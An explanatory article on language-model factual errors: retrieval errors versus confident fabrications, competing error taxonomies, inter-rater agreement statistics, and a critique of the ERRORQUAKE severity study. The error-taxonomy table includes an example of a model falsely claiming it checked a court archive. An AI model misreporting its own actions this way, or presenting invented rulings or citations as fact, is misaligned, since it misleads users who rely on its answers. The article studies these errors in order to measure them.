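# Retrieval errors and confident fabrication in language models: how the kind of wrong answer changes with its severity

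## Wrong answers, their severity and the measurement of agreement

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People now ask such systems about medicine, history and law, and some of the answers they get are false but read exactly like the true ones. These false answers are usually called "hallucinations", though not everyone means the same thing by the word. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found two executives at one company, Thomson Reuters, using it in two senses. One apparently meant only an invented case, statute or regulation, while the other meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false.

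A language model makes a retrieval error when it gets a detail wrong about something real, such as the year of a court ruling, and a fabrication when it invents the ruling and states it as fact. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a preprint on 21 open-weight models, reported that mild errors are mostly retrieval errors and that fabrications are the largest group among severe ones. That result is partly circular, because the paper's 0-to-4 severity scale reserves its top two levels for fabrications. How much of it still holds depends on the definitions of recall and severity, and on how closely the human graders agree.

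### Recall from parameters and document search

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The model stores what it learned about a court case in heavily compressed form, in the same numbers as its grammar, rather than in a table of facts. It answers a question about the case by producing a probable continuation. "Retrieval" in "retrieval error" means recall from the parameters.

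Engineers also use "retrieval" for document search, which is different from a model recalling a fact from memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents from a database and passes them to the model with the question. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's ruling against racially segregated schools. A model working "closed-book" has to produce the year from memory. If the case is obscure and the training text held little or nothing about it, the model may give a realistic-sounding year that is right only by luck. A system with search looks up the case and gives the model the record.

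Searches can also go wrong. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the legal tool Lexis+ AI cited a real case and attributed the opinion to him. The search had probably matched his name to that of a plaintiff, William Luther. The term "retrieval error" does not cover this kind of failed search.

A model may fail to recall a fact because the fact is not stored in its parameters or because the model cannot retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, varying the wording and the direction (what did X do,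 and who did it). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because storage required success on only one of the two passage tasks, whereas recall required success on all four questions. Still, the direction of the gap fits other evidence. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of training by trial and reward, concluded that a correct answer can be among a model's improbable outputs, and so be missed when the model gives only its most likely one, and that rewarding the model's rare successes can make the correct answer more likely.

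Nobody can tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it. A model may give a wrong year because it garbled a stored fact or because it had no stored fact and guessed. The category "retrieval error" covers answers that get a detail wrong about something real, and the faulty recall implied by the name is an inference.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks which ruling held that segregated public schools violate the US Constitution, which court decided it, and when.

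| Answer | Relation to the facts | Kind of error | Doubt expressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown v. Board of Education*, US Supreme Court, 1954 | Correct | None | No |
| *Brown v. Board of Education*, US Supreme Court, 1945 | Real ruling, wrong year | Retrieval error | No |
| *Brown v. Board of Education*, Supreme Court of Kansas, 1954 | Real ruling, wrong court | Retrieval error | No |
| *Ellery v. Marston County School Board*, US Supreme Court, 1951 | No such ruling | Fabrication | No |
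| "I don't know" | Makes no claim | None | Yes |

The wrong year and the wrong court are the same kind of error, but they differ in severity. A historian might object to both, but a lawyer would mind the wrong court far more, since a ruling of the Kansas court does not bind courts in other states and a ruling of the US Supreme Court on the Constitution does. Fabrications vary as well. A model could invent the whole ruling, or describe *Brown* correctly and add one made-up quotation. In *HAD*, a system for detecting hallucinations, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the second case "fictional attribution", meaning invented information about a real entity. They distinguish it from the "fabricated entity", which has no real-world basis, and from the "factual recall error". Wang's taxonomy has six kinds of error, divided somewhat differently.

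Expressed confidence varies independently of both. Any of the three wrong answers could carry a warning such as "possibly 1945, but check". It would still be a retrieval error and the year would be just as wrong, but the reader would have a reason to look it up. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, and they restrict the word "hallucination" to confident errors. Their definition concerns only wording, so an answer can count as confident even when the model assigns it a low probability.

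Researchers often blur this distinction. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

### What an error rate leaves out

The standard way to grade a model is to count its wrong answers. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models whether a given case exists, which court decided it, who wrote the majority opinion and, for overruled cases, in what year the overruling came. For questions with a known answer they computed

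$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}[\text{response} \neq \text{response}']$$

where response′ is the correct answer, *N* is the number of questions, and the term in the sum equals 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The formula has no room for a mismatch of 2. The year 1945 adds one count, and so does *Ellery v. Marston County School Board*. Three wrong years among five answers would give the same rate as three invented rulings, and this is Wang's complaint about the usual benchmarks.

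The rate also depends on how the grader treats "I don't know", so two published error rates may differ widely even if the models gave the same answers. Dahl and colleagues count an abstention as a non-hallucination, so the five answers above score 3 out of 5, or 60%. Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted answers out, which makes it 3 out of 4, or 75%. A grader who counts everything except the correct answer as wrong gets 4 out of 5, or 80%. The older *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classes "I don't know" separately, as non-factual but not hallucinated.

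### Errors against the world and against a supplied text

Each answer in the table is right if it matches the facts about the world. In tasks that supply a text, the answer should match that text, as a summary should match the document and a clinical note should match the consultation. Xu and colleagues call agreement with the world "factuality" and agreement with the text "faithfulness", which also includes following the instructions and staying consistent within the answer.

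Faithfulness to the prompt and factual accuracy can conflict. If a user pastes in an article that misdates *Brown* to 1955 and asks when, according to the article, the ruling came, the answer "1955" is faithful but false, "1954" is true but unfaithful, and "1945" is neither true nor faithful. Dahl and colleagues point out that no model can satisfy both standards when the prompt contradicts the facts, so someone has to decide which matters more for the task, and they choose factual accuracy for a lawyer doing research.

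Both standards apply to an answer that cites a source. An answer is misgrounded if it cites a real source that does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a response that correctly says the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cites the unrelated case *Miranda v. Arizona*. The claim about the Constitution is true, but the citation falsely implies that *Miranda* supports it. They count such an answer as a hallucination, but treat an answer with no citation as incomplete because it asserts nothing false.

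Older papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which add information that the source cannot confirm. The split dates from when researchers mostly studied tasks with a source text, such as summarisation. Later authors extended "extrinsic" to cover errors about the world in answers with no source text, so the two terms no longer have fixed meanings.

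### Severity by content and by consequence

One way to grade severity is by content, meaning how much of the answer is wrong and how central the wrong part is. The five answers are easy to order this way. The answer with the wrong year gets a detail wrong, the one with the wrong court gets a more important detail wrong, and the one with the invented ruling contains nothing usable.

Ranking wrong answers by what a reader would do because of them can change their order of severity. A lawyer who looks up the invented case *Ellery v. Marston County School Board* finds nothing and discards it, but an answer that cites a real case wrongly passes that check. Magesh and colleagues describe a Lexis+ AI response about abortion law that linked to a genuine case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had not been overturned. The response relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*,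 which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and so it stated the wrong legal test. To catch the error, a reader has to open the source, understand it and know that *Casey* was overruled. Magesh and colleagues judge such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are subtler and harder to spot. This is an argument about how readers behave, not a measurement of harm, and it assumes that readers check citations. If they don't, they are not protected by how easy an invented case is to expose.

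The consequence of a wrong answer depends on who reads it and how they use it, so a grader who sees only a question and an answer has to imagine both. In practice, scales mix judgments of content and consequence. On Wang's scale, level 1.0 is a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, while level 1.5 is a claim that might lead a reader who acts on it to a modestly wrong conclusion. The top two levels require invented information, presented confidently. A single score therefore combines severity with the kind of error and the confidence expressed, so a statistical link between severity and kind is partly a result of how the scale was built.

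### Agreement between raters

Sorting errors into kinds and scoring their severity both take human judgement, and the results mean little if another person would have judged differently. The simplest check is the share of items on which two raters agree, which *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012) describes as the traditional measure. This share overstates the raters' reliability because people who don't know the right answer and guess will still agree some of the time, a point McHugh credits to the statistician Jacob Cohen.

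Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains the fraction as the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

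Say two raters sort 100 wrong answers into retrieval errors and fabrications. They both choose "retrieval error" for 70 answers and "fabrication" for 15, so $P_o$ is 0.85. Over the whole set, the first rater chose "retrieval error" 80 times and the second 75 times. Chance agreement, by the method in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, comes from multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products:

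$$P_e = 0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

If both raters had split the answers evenly between the two labels, $P_e$ would have been 0.50, and 85 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa therefore depends on how common each category is, so comparing it between studies with different mixes of errors needs some care.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure considerably. Xu and colleagues had two annotators check whether each example in their test set fitted its assigned type. They report 80.56% raw agreement and say that 66.37% of the examples passed. If the examples that passed were those both annotators accepted, and if each annotator accepted half of the examples they disagreed on, a rough estimate of kappa would be about 0.47.

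Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Wang reports a value of 0.83 for three raters sorting errors into the six kinds. In a widely used set of labels, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these labels, acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

For numerical scores such as severity, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, with disagreement between raters making up the rest. Studies report it for a single rater and for the average of several, as *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* does for three evaluators of dental advice. The figure for the average is always the more flattering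 one when agreement is positive but imperfect, since individual quirks partly cancel out. For *k* raters the two are related by

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

Wang's severity scores have an ICC of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. The second figure is higher because the scores were averaged, not because the raters agreed more. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports ICCs of 0.25 and 0.50 for ratings of the accuracy of chatbot answers about back surgery, so most of the variation in a single rater's scores there came from something other than differences between the answers.

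Rank correlation measures only how closely two sets of scores agree on order, from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). If human raters place four models in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and an automatic grader swaps the middle two, Spearman's correlation, the common version, is 0.8. Wang computed a severity slope for each of 15 models, which measures how quickly errors become less frequent as severity rises, once from human scores and once from the scores of other language models acting as judges. The rank correlation between the two sets of slopes was 0.89. This supports using the judges to order models by slope, but it doesn't show that their scores are right, because judges that overestimated every model's slope by the same amount would still produce a correlation of 1.

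## Six kinds of factual error and how reliably people tell them apart

Three expert raters sorted the errors in Wang's human-checked sample of 519 responses into six kinds. Retrieval errors were the most common (35.9% of errors), followed by fabrications (21.6%), amplifications (20.1%), reasoning errors (10.7%), format errors (7.2%) and metacognitive failures (4.4%).

The paper names the six kinds of error but does not define them. It says the released materials include the raters' full instructions, but the preprint's page on Zenodo, a public research repository, holds only the PDF, and searches for the title found no separate page with code or data. The meanings in the table are therefore inferred from the category names, the wording of the severity scale, and similar categories in other research. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the study.

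| Kind | Share of errors | Probable meaning | Example | Most easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 35.9% | A wrong detail about something real | *Brown v. Board of Education* dated to 1945 | Fabrication |
| Fabrication | 21.6% | Invented content stated as fact | The non-existent ruling *Ellery v. Marston County School Board* | Retrieval |
| Amplification | 20.1% | A true or nearly true claim blown up into a false one | "*Brown* ended school segregation across the country within a year" | Fabrication |
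| Reasoning | 10.7% | Correct facts, wrong conclusion | "*Plessy* came in 1896 and *Brown* in 1954, 48 years later" | Retrieval |
| Format | 7.2% | An answer in the wrong form | A list of rulings, newest first, when the user asked for oldest first | Reasoning |
| Metacognitive failure | 4.4% | A false picture of what the model itself knows or has done | "I checked this date in the court's archive", from a model with no access to it | Fabrication |

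### Where the six kinds blur

The distinction between retrieval error and fabrication matters most for Wang's claim, but some answers fit both categories. Suppose a model cites a real article by its correct title but invents a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). This is a retrieval error because a detail about a real article is wrong, but it is also a fabrication because the DOI does not exist. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a document-search system about papers the scientists had written. The system often attached false DOIs, journal names or authors to otherwise valid references. The researchers classify these errors as hallucinations, together with wholly invented citations. A rater who judged by whether the article is real would instead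 group the false details with wrong dates, as retrieval errors.

Amplification is the hardest of the six names to interpret. It may mean exaggeration, as in the table, or it may mean a small slip that grows as the model keeps writing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a case of the second sort. Asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", when in the paper it stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction". It then discussed the wrong kind of sound source, in an explanation that fit the mistaken expansion and might have convinced a non-expert. This answer would clearly be an amplification under the second meaning, but under the first it would probably count as a retrieval error or a fabrication. Since a fifth of the errors carry this label, the missing definition matters more here than anywhere except at the border of fabrication.

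People can recognize a reasoning error only if the model shows its steps. In the table's example, the two dates are right but the subtraction is wrong (the gap is 58 years). If the model had written only "48 years", nobody could tell whether it subtracted incorrectly or retrieved one of the dates incorrectly. When answers are short, people probably label some reasoning errors as retrieval errors.

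Format errors do not fit well on a scale from trivial imprecision to fabrication, because a badly ordered list can contain only true statements. Each model had a limit of 500 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so this category may include answers cut off at that limit.

Defined broadly, metacognitive failure would include every fabrication in the study, because confidently presenting an invented ruling means misjudging one's own knowledge. Its share was just 4.4%, which suggests that the raters used the label only when no other kind fitted, or only when the answer made an explicit false statement about the model's own knowledge.

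Many answers contain several errors, but each answer in Wang's study got one label. For example, an answer might misdate *Brown* to 1945 and then quote a dissent, which must be invented because the ruling was unanimous. A rater who labels the first error would choose retrieval, while one who labels the worst would choose fabrication. If the raters went by the worst error, long answers would tend to count as fabrications because they offer more chances to invent something.

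### What a kappa of 0.83 means for six categories

For several raters choosing among fixed categories, the chance agreement in the kappa formula is the sum of the squared shares:

$$P_e = 0.359^2 + 0.216^2 + 0.201^2 + 0.107^2 + 0.072^2 + 0.044^2 \approx 0.23$$

Turning the kappa formula round then gives the observed agreement:

$$P_o = P_e + \kappa\,(1 - P_e) = 0.23 + 0.83 \times 0.77 \approx 0.87$$

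Any two of the three raters thus gave an answer the same label about 87% of the time. This figure assumes that the published shares pool all three raters' choices, and it would shift slightly if they are shares of a final agreed label. If no answer received three different labels, the raters were unanimous on about 80% of the answers and split two to one on the other 20%, since only one pair in three agrees in a two-to-one split. If some answers did receive three different labels, the unanimous share would be higher, but never above 87%.

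The paper gives no separate kappa for each kind of error, but the overall figure limits how unreliable the common labels can be. Over 100 answers, each rater uses the label "fabrication" about 21.6 times, so two raters together use it 43.2 times. They disagree on 13 of the 100 answers. In the worst case, exactly one rater chooses "fabrication" in all 13 disagreements. That leaves 30.2 of the 43.2 uses matched, so a second rater would still confirm about 70% of the first rater's fabrication labels. The kappa for whether or not an answer is a fabrication would then be 0.62. By the same calculation, a second rater would confirm at least 82% of the first rater's retrieval error labels.

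A kappa of 0.83 guarantees almost no agreement on the rare kinds of error. In 100 answers, two raters together use "format error" 14.4 times, and 13 of those uses could be unmatched. They use "metacognitive failure" 8.8 times, and all of those could be unmatched, so the raters could have reached this kappa without ever agreeing on a metacognitive failure. That extreme case is unlikely, but the paper's figures don't rule it out. Metacognitive failures are also few in number. Even if all 519 responses had contained an error, 4.4% would be only 23 answers.

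The calculation supports using the fabrication share in rough comparisons. It doesn't show that the raters separated fabrications from other errors correctly, because they would agree just as well if they all followed a doubtful rule. If the instructions told them to count every non-existent DOI as a fabrication, they would agree on those answers, and the fabrication share would be higher than under the opposite rule.

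### Labels for text and labels for causes

Wang calls the six kinds of error "mechanisms", and two of them, retrieval and reasoning, are named after processes inside the model. The raters saw only the model's answers, which don't show what caused them.

Xu and colleagues' data set is a clear example of errors whose label doesn't match their cause. They define a factual recall error partly by its cause, as a wrong fact that results from the model's inability to recall or access the relevant knowledge. But they produced the recall errors in their data by giving GPT-4o correct answers and telling it to introduce errors that fit the definition of a chosen type, with three examples to follow. GPT-4o therefore had the correct fact in its prompt when it wrote the wrong one. The results still pass as recall errors because a wrong year inserted on purpose reads the same as a misremembered one.

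Wang's case is better in one respect, because his raters labelled mistakes that models made while trying to answer. The label "retrieval" may well describe the cause of many of these mistakes, but testing this requires a different kind of evidence, such as the same model's answers to reworded questions or measurements of its internal activity.

### Other ways of sorting the same answers

Xu and colleagues distinguish 11 types of hallucination, 7 for faithfulness and 4 for factuality. They divide the factual types by whether established knowledge can refute the claim. It can refute recall errors, which get a single fact wrong, and inference errors, which confuse periods, people or events, or reverse cause and effect. The other two types, fabricated entities and fictional attributions, cannot be refuted this way. Their example of a recall error is an answer that names BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF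 as three pre-trained language models. The answer is wrong only about TF-IDF, which is a formula for weighting words in a document.

Raters can apply the refutability test without guessing at causes, but it works less well for things that have complete public records. The US Supreme Court publishes its decisions, so a reader can establish that *Ellery v. Marston County School Board* is not among them. The test therefore classes this invented ruling as contradicting established knowledge, even though it also fits the definition of a fabricated entity. The test works better for a made-up remark by a real judge, which no record is likely to confirm or rule out.

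Martin-Boyle and colleagues based their categories on experts' complaints instead of definitions. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers of a system built on Mixtral, an open-weight model. The team grouped the comments into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Their scheme makes a distinction similar to the one between retrieval error and fabrication. In one answer, the system gave the differences between two sets of results as less than 2% in one comparison and up to 16% in another, when the source gave a range of 1–14%. The researchers classed this as partly incorrect, but they called it a hallucination when the system gave performance figures that the papers did not support at all. The distinction depends on whether the false number corresponds to a real one, which only someone who knows the paper can tell. Other inventions were easier to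 spot, such as references to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 of a paper with four tables.

Their categories can overlap, so an answer with a wrong figure and an invented citation gets both labels. This avoids the forced choice in Wang's scheme, but the shares no longer add up to 100%.

In the third scheme, a language model sorts the errors. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, collected failures of 83 models on 35 test sets and sampled about 7,000 of them. For each failure, an analyst model received the question and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It listed what a correct solution needed, checked the failed answer against the list and wrote a short label for the first major error. It then grouped these labels into categories, revised the categories as it saw more labels, and assigned every label to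 one of the resulting 17 categories.

Labelling only the first major error makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step spoils all the later ones. It suits factual answers less well. In the answer with the wrong year and the invented dissent, the analyst would probably record the year and never count the dissent, even though the two errors are independent.

More importantly for Wang's claim, one of the 17 categories, "Factual Error", covers both inaccurate and fabricated facts. Anyone using the categories to check whether severe errors are more often fabrications would first have to split this one. It ranks only 11th by frequency, but that is no evidence that factual errors are rare in ordinary question answering. Many of the test sets involve code, tables or calls to software tools, where a model has few facts to get wrong.

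The table classifies five errors under each of the four schemes. The classifications follow from the published definitions, except for Wang's scheme, where they follow from the readings above.

| Wrong answer | Wang | Xu and colleagues | Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown* dated to 1945 | Retrieval | Factual recall error | Basic accuracy issue | Factual error |
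| Real article with a non-existent DOI | Retrieval or fabrication | Fictional attribution | Hallucinated citation information | Factual error |
| Invented ruling | Fabrication | Fabricated entity | Hallucinated citation information | Factual error |
| Right dates, wrong subtraction | Reasoning | Contradiction within the output | Self-contradiction | Computation error |
| The year given, but not the court the user also asked for | No clear place | Task requirement inconsistency | Incomplete answer | Missing required element |

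The last row shows a gap in Wang's scheme, where none of the six names refers to omissions even though the severity scale requires a correct answer to be complete. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that missing elements were the second most common kind of failure in their sample, and they say researchers have paid little attention to them. Wang's raters may have put incomplete answers under format or another category. A scheme without a place for omissions would be hard to use in medicine, where a missing detail can change a diagnosis.

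### Why some judgements produce more agreement than others

The published agreement figures come from quite different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the schemes, but they help explain what makes raters agree.

Agreement depends partly on how many choices the raters have. *HalluScoring* (2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 for a simpler judgement than a choice among six kinds. Each added category creates more cases that could go either way. Wang's raters had six fixed categories, whereas in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study the experts and the system's developer each invented labels as they read. Of the 49 resulting labels, 20 were used by both sides, 14 only by the developer and 15 only by the experts. This is not a standard agreement rate, since it counts labels rather than answers, but it gives an idea of how much people can differ before they have a common list.

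A simple question doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Xu and colleagues' annotators only had to check each example against its assigned type, yet they agreed 80.56% of the time, less than the 87% implied for Wang's six-way choice. They also had to reject an example if it failed any of several further criteria, so one verdict could combine many small judgments. If two annotators agree 96% of the time on each of five criteria, their overall agreement can fall to about 82%. The examples were also artificial, and many failed the annotators' check even though GPT-4o had already screened its own output. This is a reason for some caution about having a language model do all the sorting, though not every rejected example had the wrong type.

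Agreement also depends on whether someone has already found the error. Wang's raters classified whole answers that already counted as wrong. Annotators who must mark the exact words at fault have a much harder job. In a translation study from October 2026, the passages that people marked overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that both annotators marked exactly the same text. A low score partly reflects disagreement about where an error begins and ends. If one annotator marks "1945" and another marks "decided in 1945" for the same error, their F1 score, measured in words, is only 0.5.

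But people also miss errors altogether. In the second part of their study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten more scientists to judge answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist of error types. Without the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their work, but only one noticed false citation details. The researchers attributed this to chance, because that scientist had seen a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight noticed false citation details. Such errors are easy to recognise when someone checks for them, but most of the scientists did not check unprompted. Free comments alone would have suggested that misreadings were common and fabricated citations rare.

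Language models miss different errors. The detection model that Xu and colleagues trained gave the right type, or correctly found no error, for 83% of their test examples. But its F1 score was only 0.36 on recall errors and 0.27 on inference errors, mostly because it classified the false statements as true. The researchers attribute this to insufficient background knowledge. A model can detect that a summary contradicts the document it was given by comparing the two, but it has to know when *Brown* was decided to detect that 1945 is wrong. An automatic count of error types could therefore understate retrieval errors because the counting model shares the knowledge gaps of the model it is grading.

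Training and background also affect which errors people notice. In an example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the system's developer wrote that an answer about tests of a microphone array lacked detail and left out crucial information. The expert also called it incomplete but added that it had the order of the tests wrong, which the developer could not have known. The experts also often called answers "misleading". The team later dropped that label because several kinds of error can mislead a reader, so it describes a consequence rather than a kind of error.

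The same team reports that all seven of its categories reappeared in the free comments of the ten new scientists. This supports the idea that the scheme reflects how experts think, but less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers coded the new comments themselves, using their existing labels wherever these fitted. A fairer test would give the comments to people who had never seen the scheme.

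Finally, rare categories tend to have low and unstable agreement. In the translation study, the overlap for rare categories was far below the overall figure. This is partly arithmetic. Say two raters each call 4 answers out of 100 metacognitive failures and agree on two of those. Their raw agreement on whether each answer is a metacognitive failure is 96%, because they both say "no" to nearly everything, but kappa is only 0.48, a mediocre result. If they agree on three instead of two, kappa rises to a respectable 0.74.

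Wang's raters worked under favourable conditions by most of these measures. They had a short list of kinds to choose from, judged answers already known to be wrong, and did not have to mark the exact words. Someone reading a new chatbot answer has none of these advantages, so the 0.83 can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would recognise a fabrication.

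## The ERRORQUAKE study: kinds of error at each level of severity

The three raters who sorted 519 answers by kind of error also scored them for severity, and Wang compared kind with severity. Among the mildest errors, 71% were retrieval errors and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were retrieval errors and 39% were fabrications. The fall in retrieval errors is probably real, but the rise in fabrications could come entirely from the wording of the severity scale and the way he drew the sample.

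### The questions, the sample and the raters

A language model wrote all 10,000 ERRORQUAKE questions, covering eight subject areas, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. About 6% did not match their intended difficulty, so a more capable model rewrote them. The 21 tested models then answered the questions, always choosing the most probable next token. Other language models compared each answer with a reference answer and scored the severity of any error.

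For the human study, Wang took 519 answers from 15 of the models, about 35 from each, and the three raters scored them blind. He stratified the sample by severity, drawing answers from different parts of the scale instead of picking them at random. The strata presumably follow the judges' scores, since no others can have existed at that point.

A random sample of 519 wrong answers would have included only about three from the top two severity levels, 3.5 and 4.0, too few to be of much use. Across all 21 models, the judges rated about 22% of wrong answers 2.0 or higher, but only about one in 180 at 3.5 or 4.0.

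Fabrications made up 21.6% of the errors in this stratified sample, but a random sample of the same models' errors could give a very different figure. Stratifying also tends to raise the intraclass correlation (here 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three), because a sample with many answers at both ends of the scale contains larger real differences for the raters to agree on. The same raters' correlation would probably have been lower on an ordinary mix of answers.

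### The nine levels of the scale

The scale runs from 0.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.5. The descriptions below are paraphrases, and the examples come from the paper.

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Accurate and complete | – |
| 0.5 | A slip too small to mislead a careful reader | A date off by one where it hardly matters |
| 1.0 | A wrong detail in an answer that is right overall | A wrong middle name |
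| 1.5 | A wrong claim that could lead someone acting on it slightly astray | – |
| 2.0 | A false claim of some substance that people would normally rely on | The wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5 | Several false claims, or one on the very point of the question | – |
| 3.0 | An answer built on a false central claim | The wrong law in reply to a legal question |
| 3.5 | A confident invention confined to one part of the answer | – |
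| 4.0 | Invention of a large part of the answer, with no sign of doubt | A non-existent book, statute or court case |

The criterion for rating an error changes as severity increases. Around the middle of the scale, it is whether the answer would mislead someone who relied on it. At 3.0 it is whether the central claim is false, and from 3.5 it is whether the model confidently invented something. A correct account of *Brown v. Board of Education* with one made-up quotation therefore belongs at 3.5, above an answer that names the wrong law, although everything except the quotation is usable.

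Some answers have no obvious place on the scale. "I don't know" contains no error, but it isn't a complete answer. A ruling that the model invented entirely but introduced with "possibly" can't be rated 4.0, which is for answers that show no doubt, and it isn't confident enough for 3.5. A rater has to score it 3.0 or lower, or make an exception to the rules.

Nine levels may also be more than people can use. In a pilot, one expert scored 100 answers from three models and could reliably tell only six levels apart. The expert seldom used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Most scores therefore probably fell on whole numbers, which matters for how Wang grouped the results.

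### The shares in each band

He reports the kinds of error for three bands of severity, but not every share in every band.

| Severity | Retrieval | Amplification | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 71% | Not reported | 0% |
| 1.0–2.0 | 47% | 29% | Not reported |
| 2.0–4.0 | 14% | Not reported | 39% |

Wang concludes that the "catastrophic events are predominantly fabrications", citing the fact that 39% of errors in the top band were fabrications. That is less than half. The top band also includes all errors from 2.0 upwards, whereas elsewhere in the paper "catastrophic" means 3.0 or above. Fabrications could well make up more than half of the errors at 3.0 or above, but Wang does not report their share.

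Fabrication does seem to be the largest single kind in the top band. This isn't obvious from the table, because retrieval and fabrication together account for only 53%, and in principle one of the other four kinds could make up most of the remaining 47%. The totals for the whole sample rule that out, provided that each error falls into exactly one band. Let *l*, *m* and *h* be the fractions of all errors in the lowest, middle and top bands. Retrieval errors made up 35.9% of the whole sample, so

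$$l + m + h = 1$$

$$0.71\,l + 0.47\,m + 0.14\,h = 0.359$$

Since *l* cannot be negative, *h* is at least 0.34. The top band also cannot contain more fabrications than the whole sample, so 0.39*h* is at most 0.216 and *h* is at most 0.55. The top band therefore contains between about a third and just over half of the errors.

Reasoning errors were 10.7% of the sample, so they could make up at most 32% of the top band if all of them were in it. Amplifications were 20.1% of the sample, but some were in the middle band, and the rest could make up at most 29% of the top band. Format errors and metacognitive failures were rarer still. By the same calculation, fabrications make up at most 13% of the middle band.

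The calculation also shows that the sample favours severe errors, which make up 34–55% of its errors, compared with about 22% in the judges' scores for all the answers.

### What the definitions settle in advance

By definition, an answer containing a confident invention scores at least 3.5. The 0% fabrication rate at 0.5–1.0 therefore shows only that the raters followed the scale, not how language models behave.

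The 71% for retrieval errors follows less directly from the definitions. Their examples (a date slightly off, a wrong middle name, a wrong decade) are all wrong details about real things, and may have led the raters to expect such errors. But a mild error can also be a small exaggeration, a slip in arithmetic or a badly ordered list, and the definitions allowed these to outnumber retrieval errors.

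If the raters applied the scale as written, they labelled every answer at 3.5 or 4.0 a fabrication, and the table assumes they did. The share of fabrications from 2.0 to 3.0 is unknown because it depends on how many of the top band's answers were at 3.5 or 4.0, and Wang gives no counts. The table shows what the share would be for different possible counts. Its last column estimates how common fabrications would be among answers at 2.0 or above in ordinary use, where the judges put about one such answer in 40 at 3.5 or 4.0.

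| Part of the top band at 3.5 or 4.0 | Fabrication at 2.0–3.0 | Retrieval at 2.0–3.0 | Other kinds at 2.0–3.0 | Fabrication from 2.0 up, in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 37% | 14% | 48% | 39% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% | 52% | 34% |
| 20% | 24% | 18% | 59% | 26% |
| 30% | 13% | 20% | 67% | 15% |
| 39% | 0% | 23% | 77% | 2% |

The retrieval column hardly changes. Even in the bottom row, retrieval errors make up only 23% of the errors from 2.0 to 3.0, less than half their share in the middle band. The definitions did not force this result. The paper's examples for these levels, such as a wrong year, a wrong country of origin, a wrong person and a wrong law, are all retrieval errors by the meaning used here. Raters who followed the examples should have found many retrieval errors, but at least 77% of the errors were of another kind. This gives some support to the claim that retrieval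 errors become less common as errors get worse.

The fabrication column falls from 37% to zero. In the bottom row, every fabrication in the top band is at a level the scale defines for fabrications, and the typical error between 2.0 and 3.0 is an amplification, a reasoning mistake or something else. This row also fits the scale best, since a rater applying the scale strictly would move any confident fabrication up to 3.5 and leave only hedged ones below.

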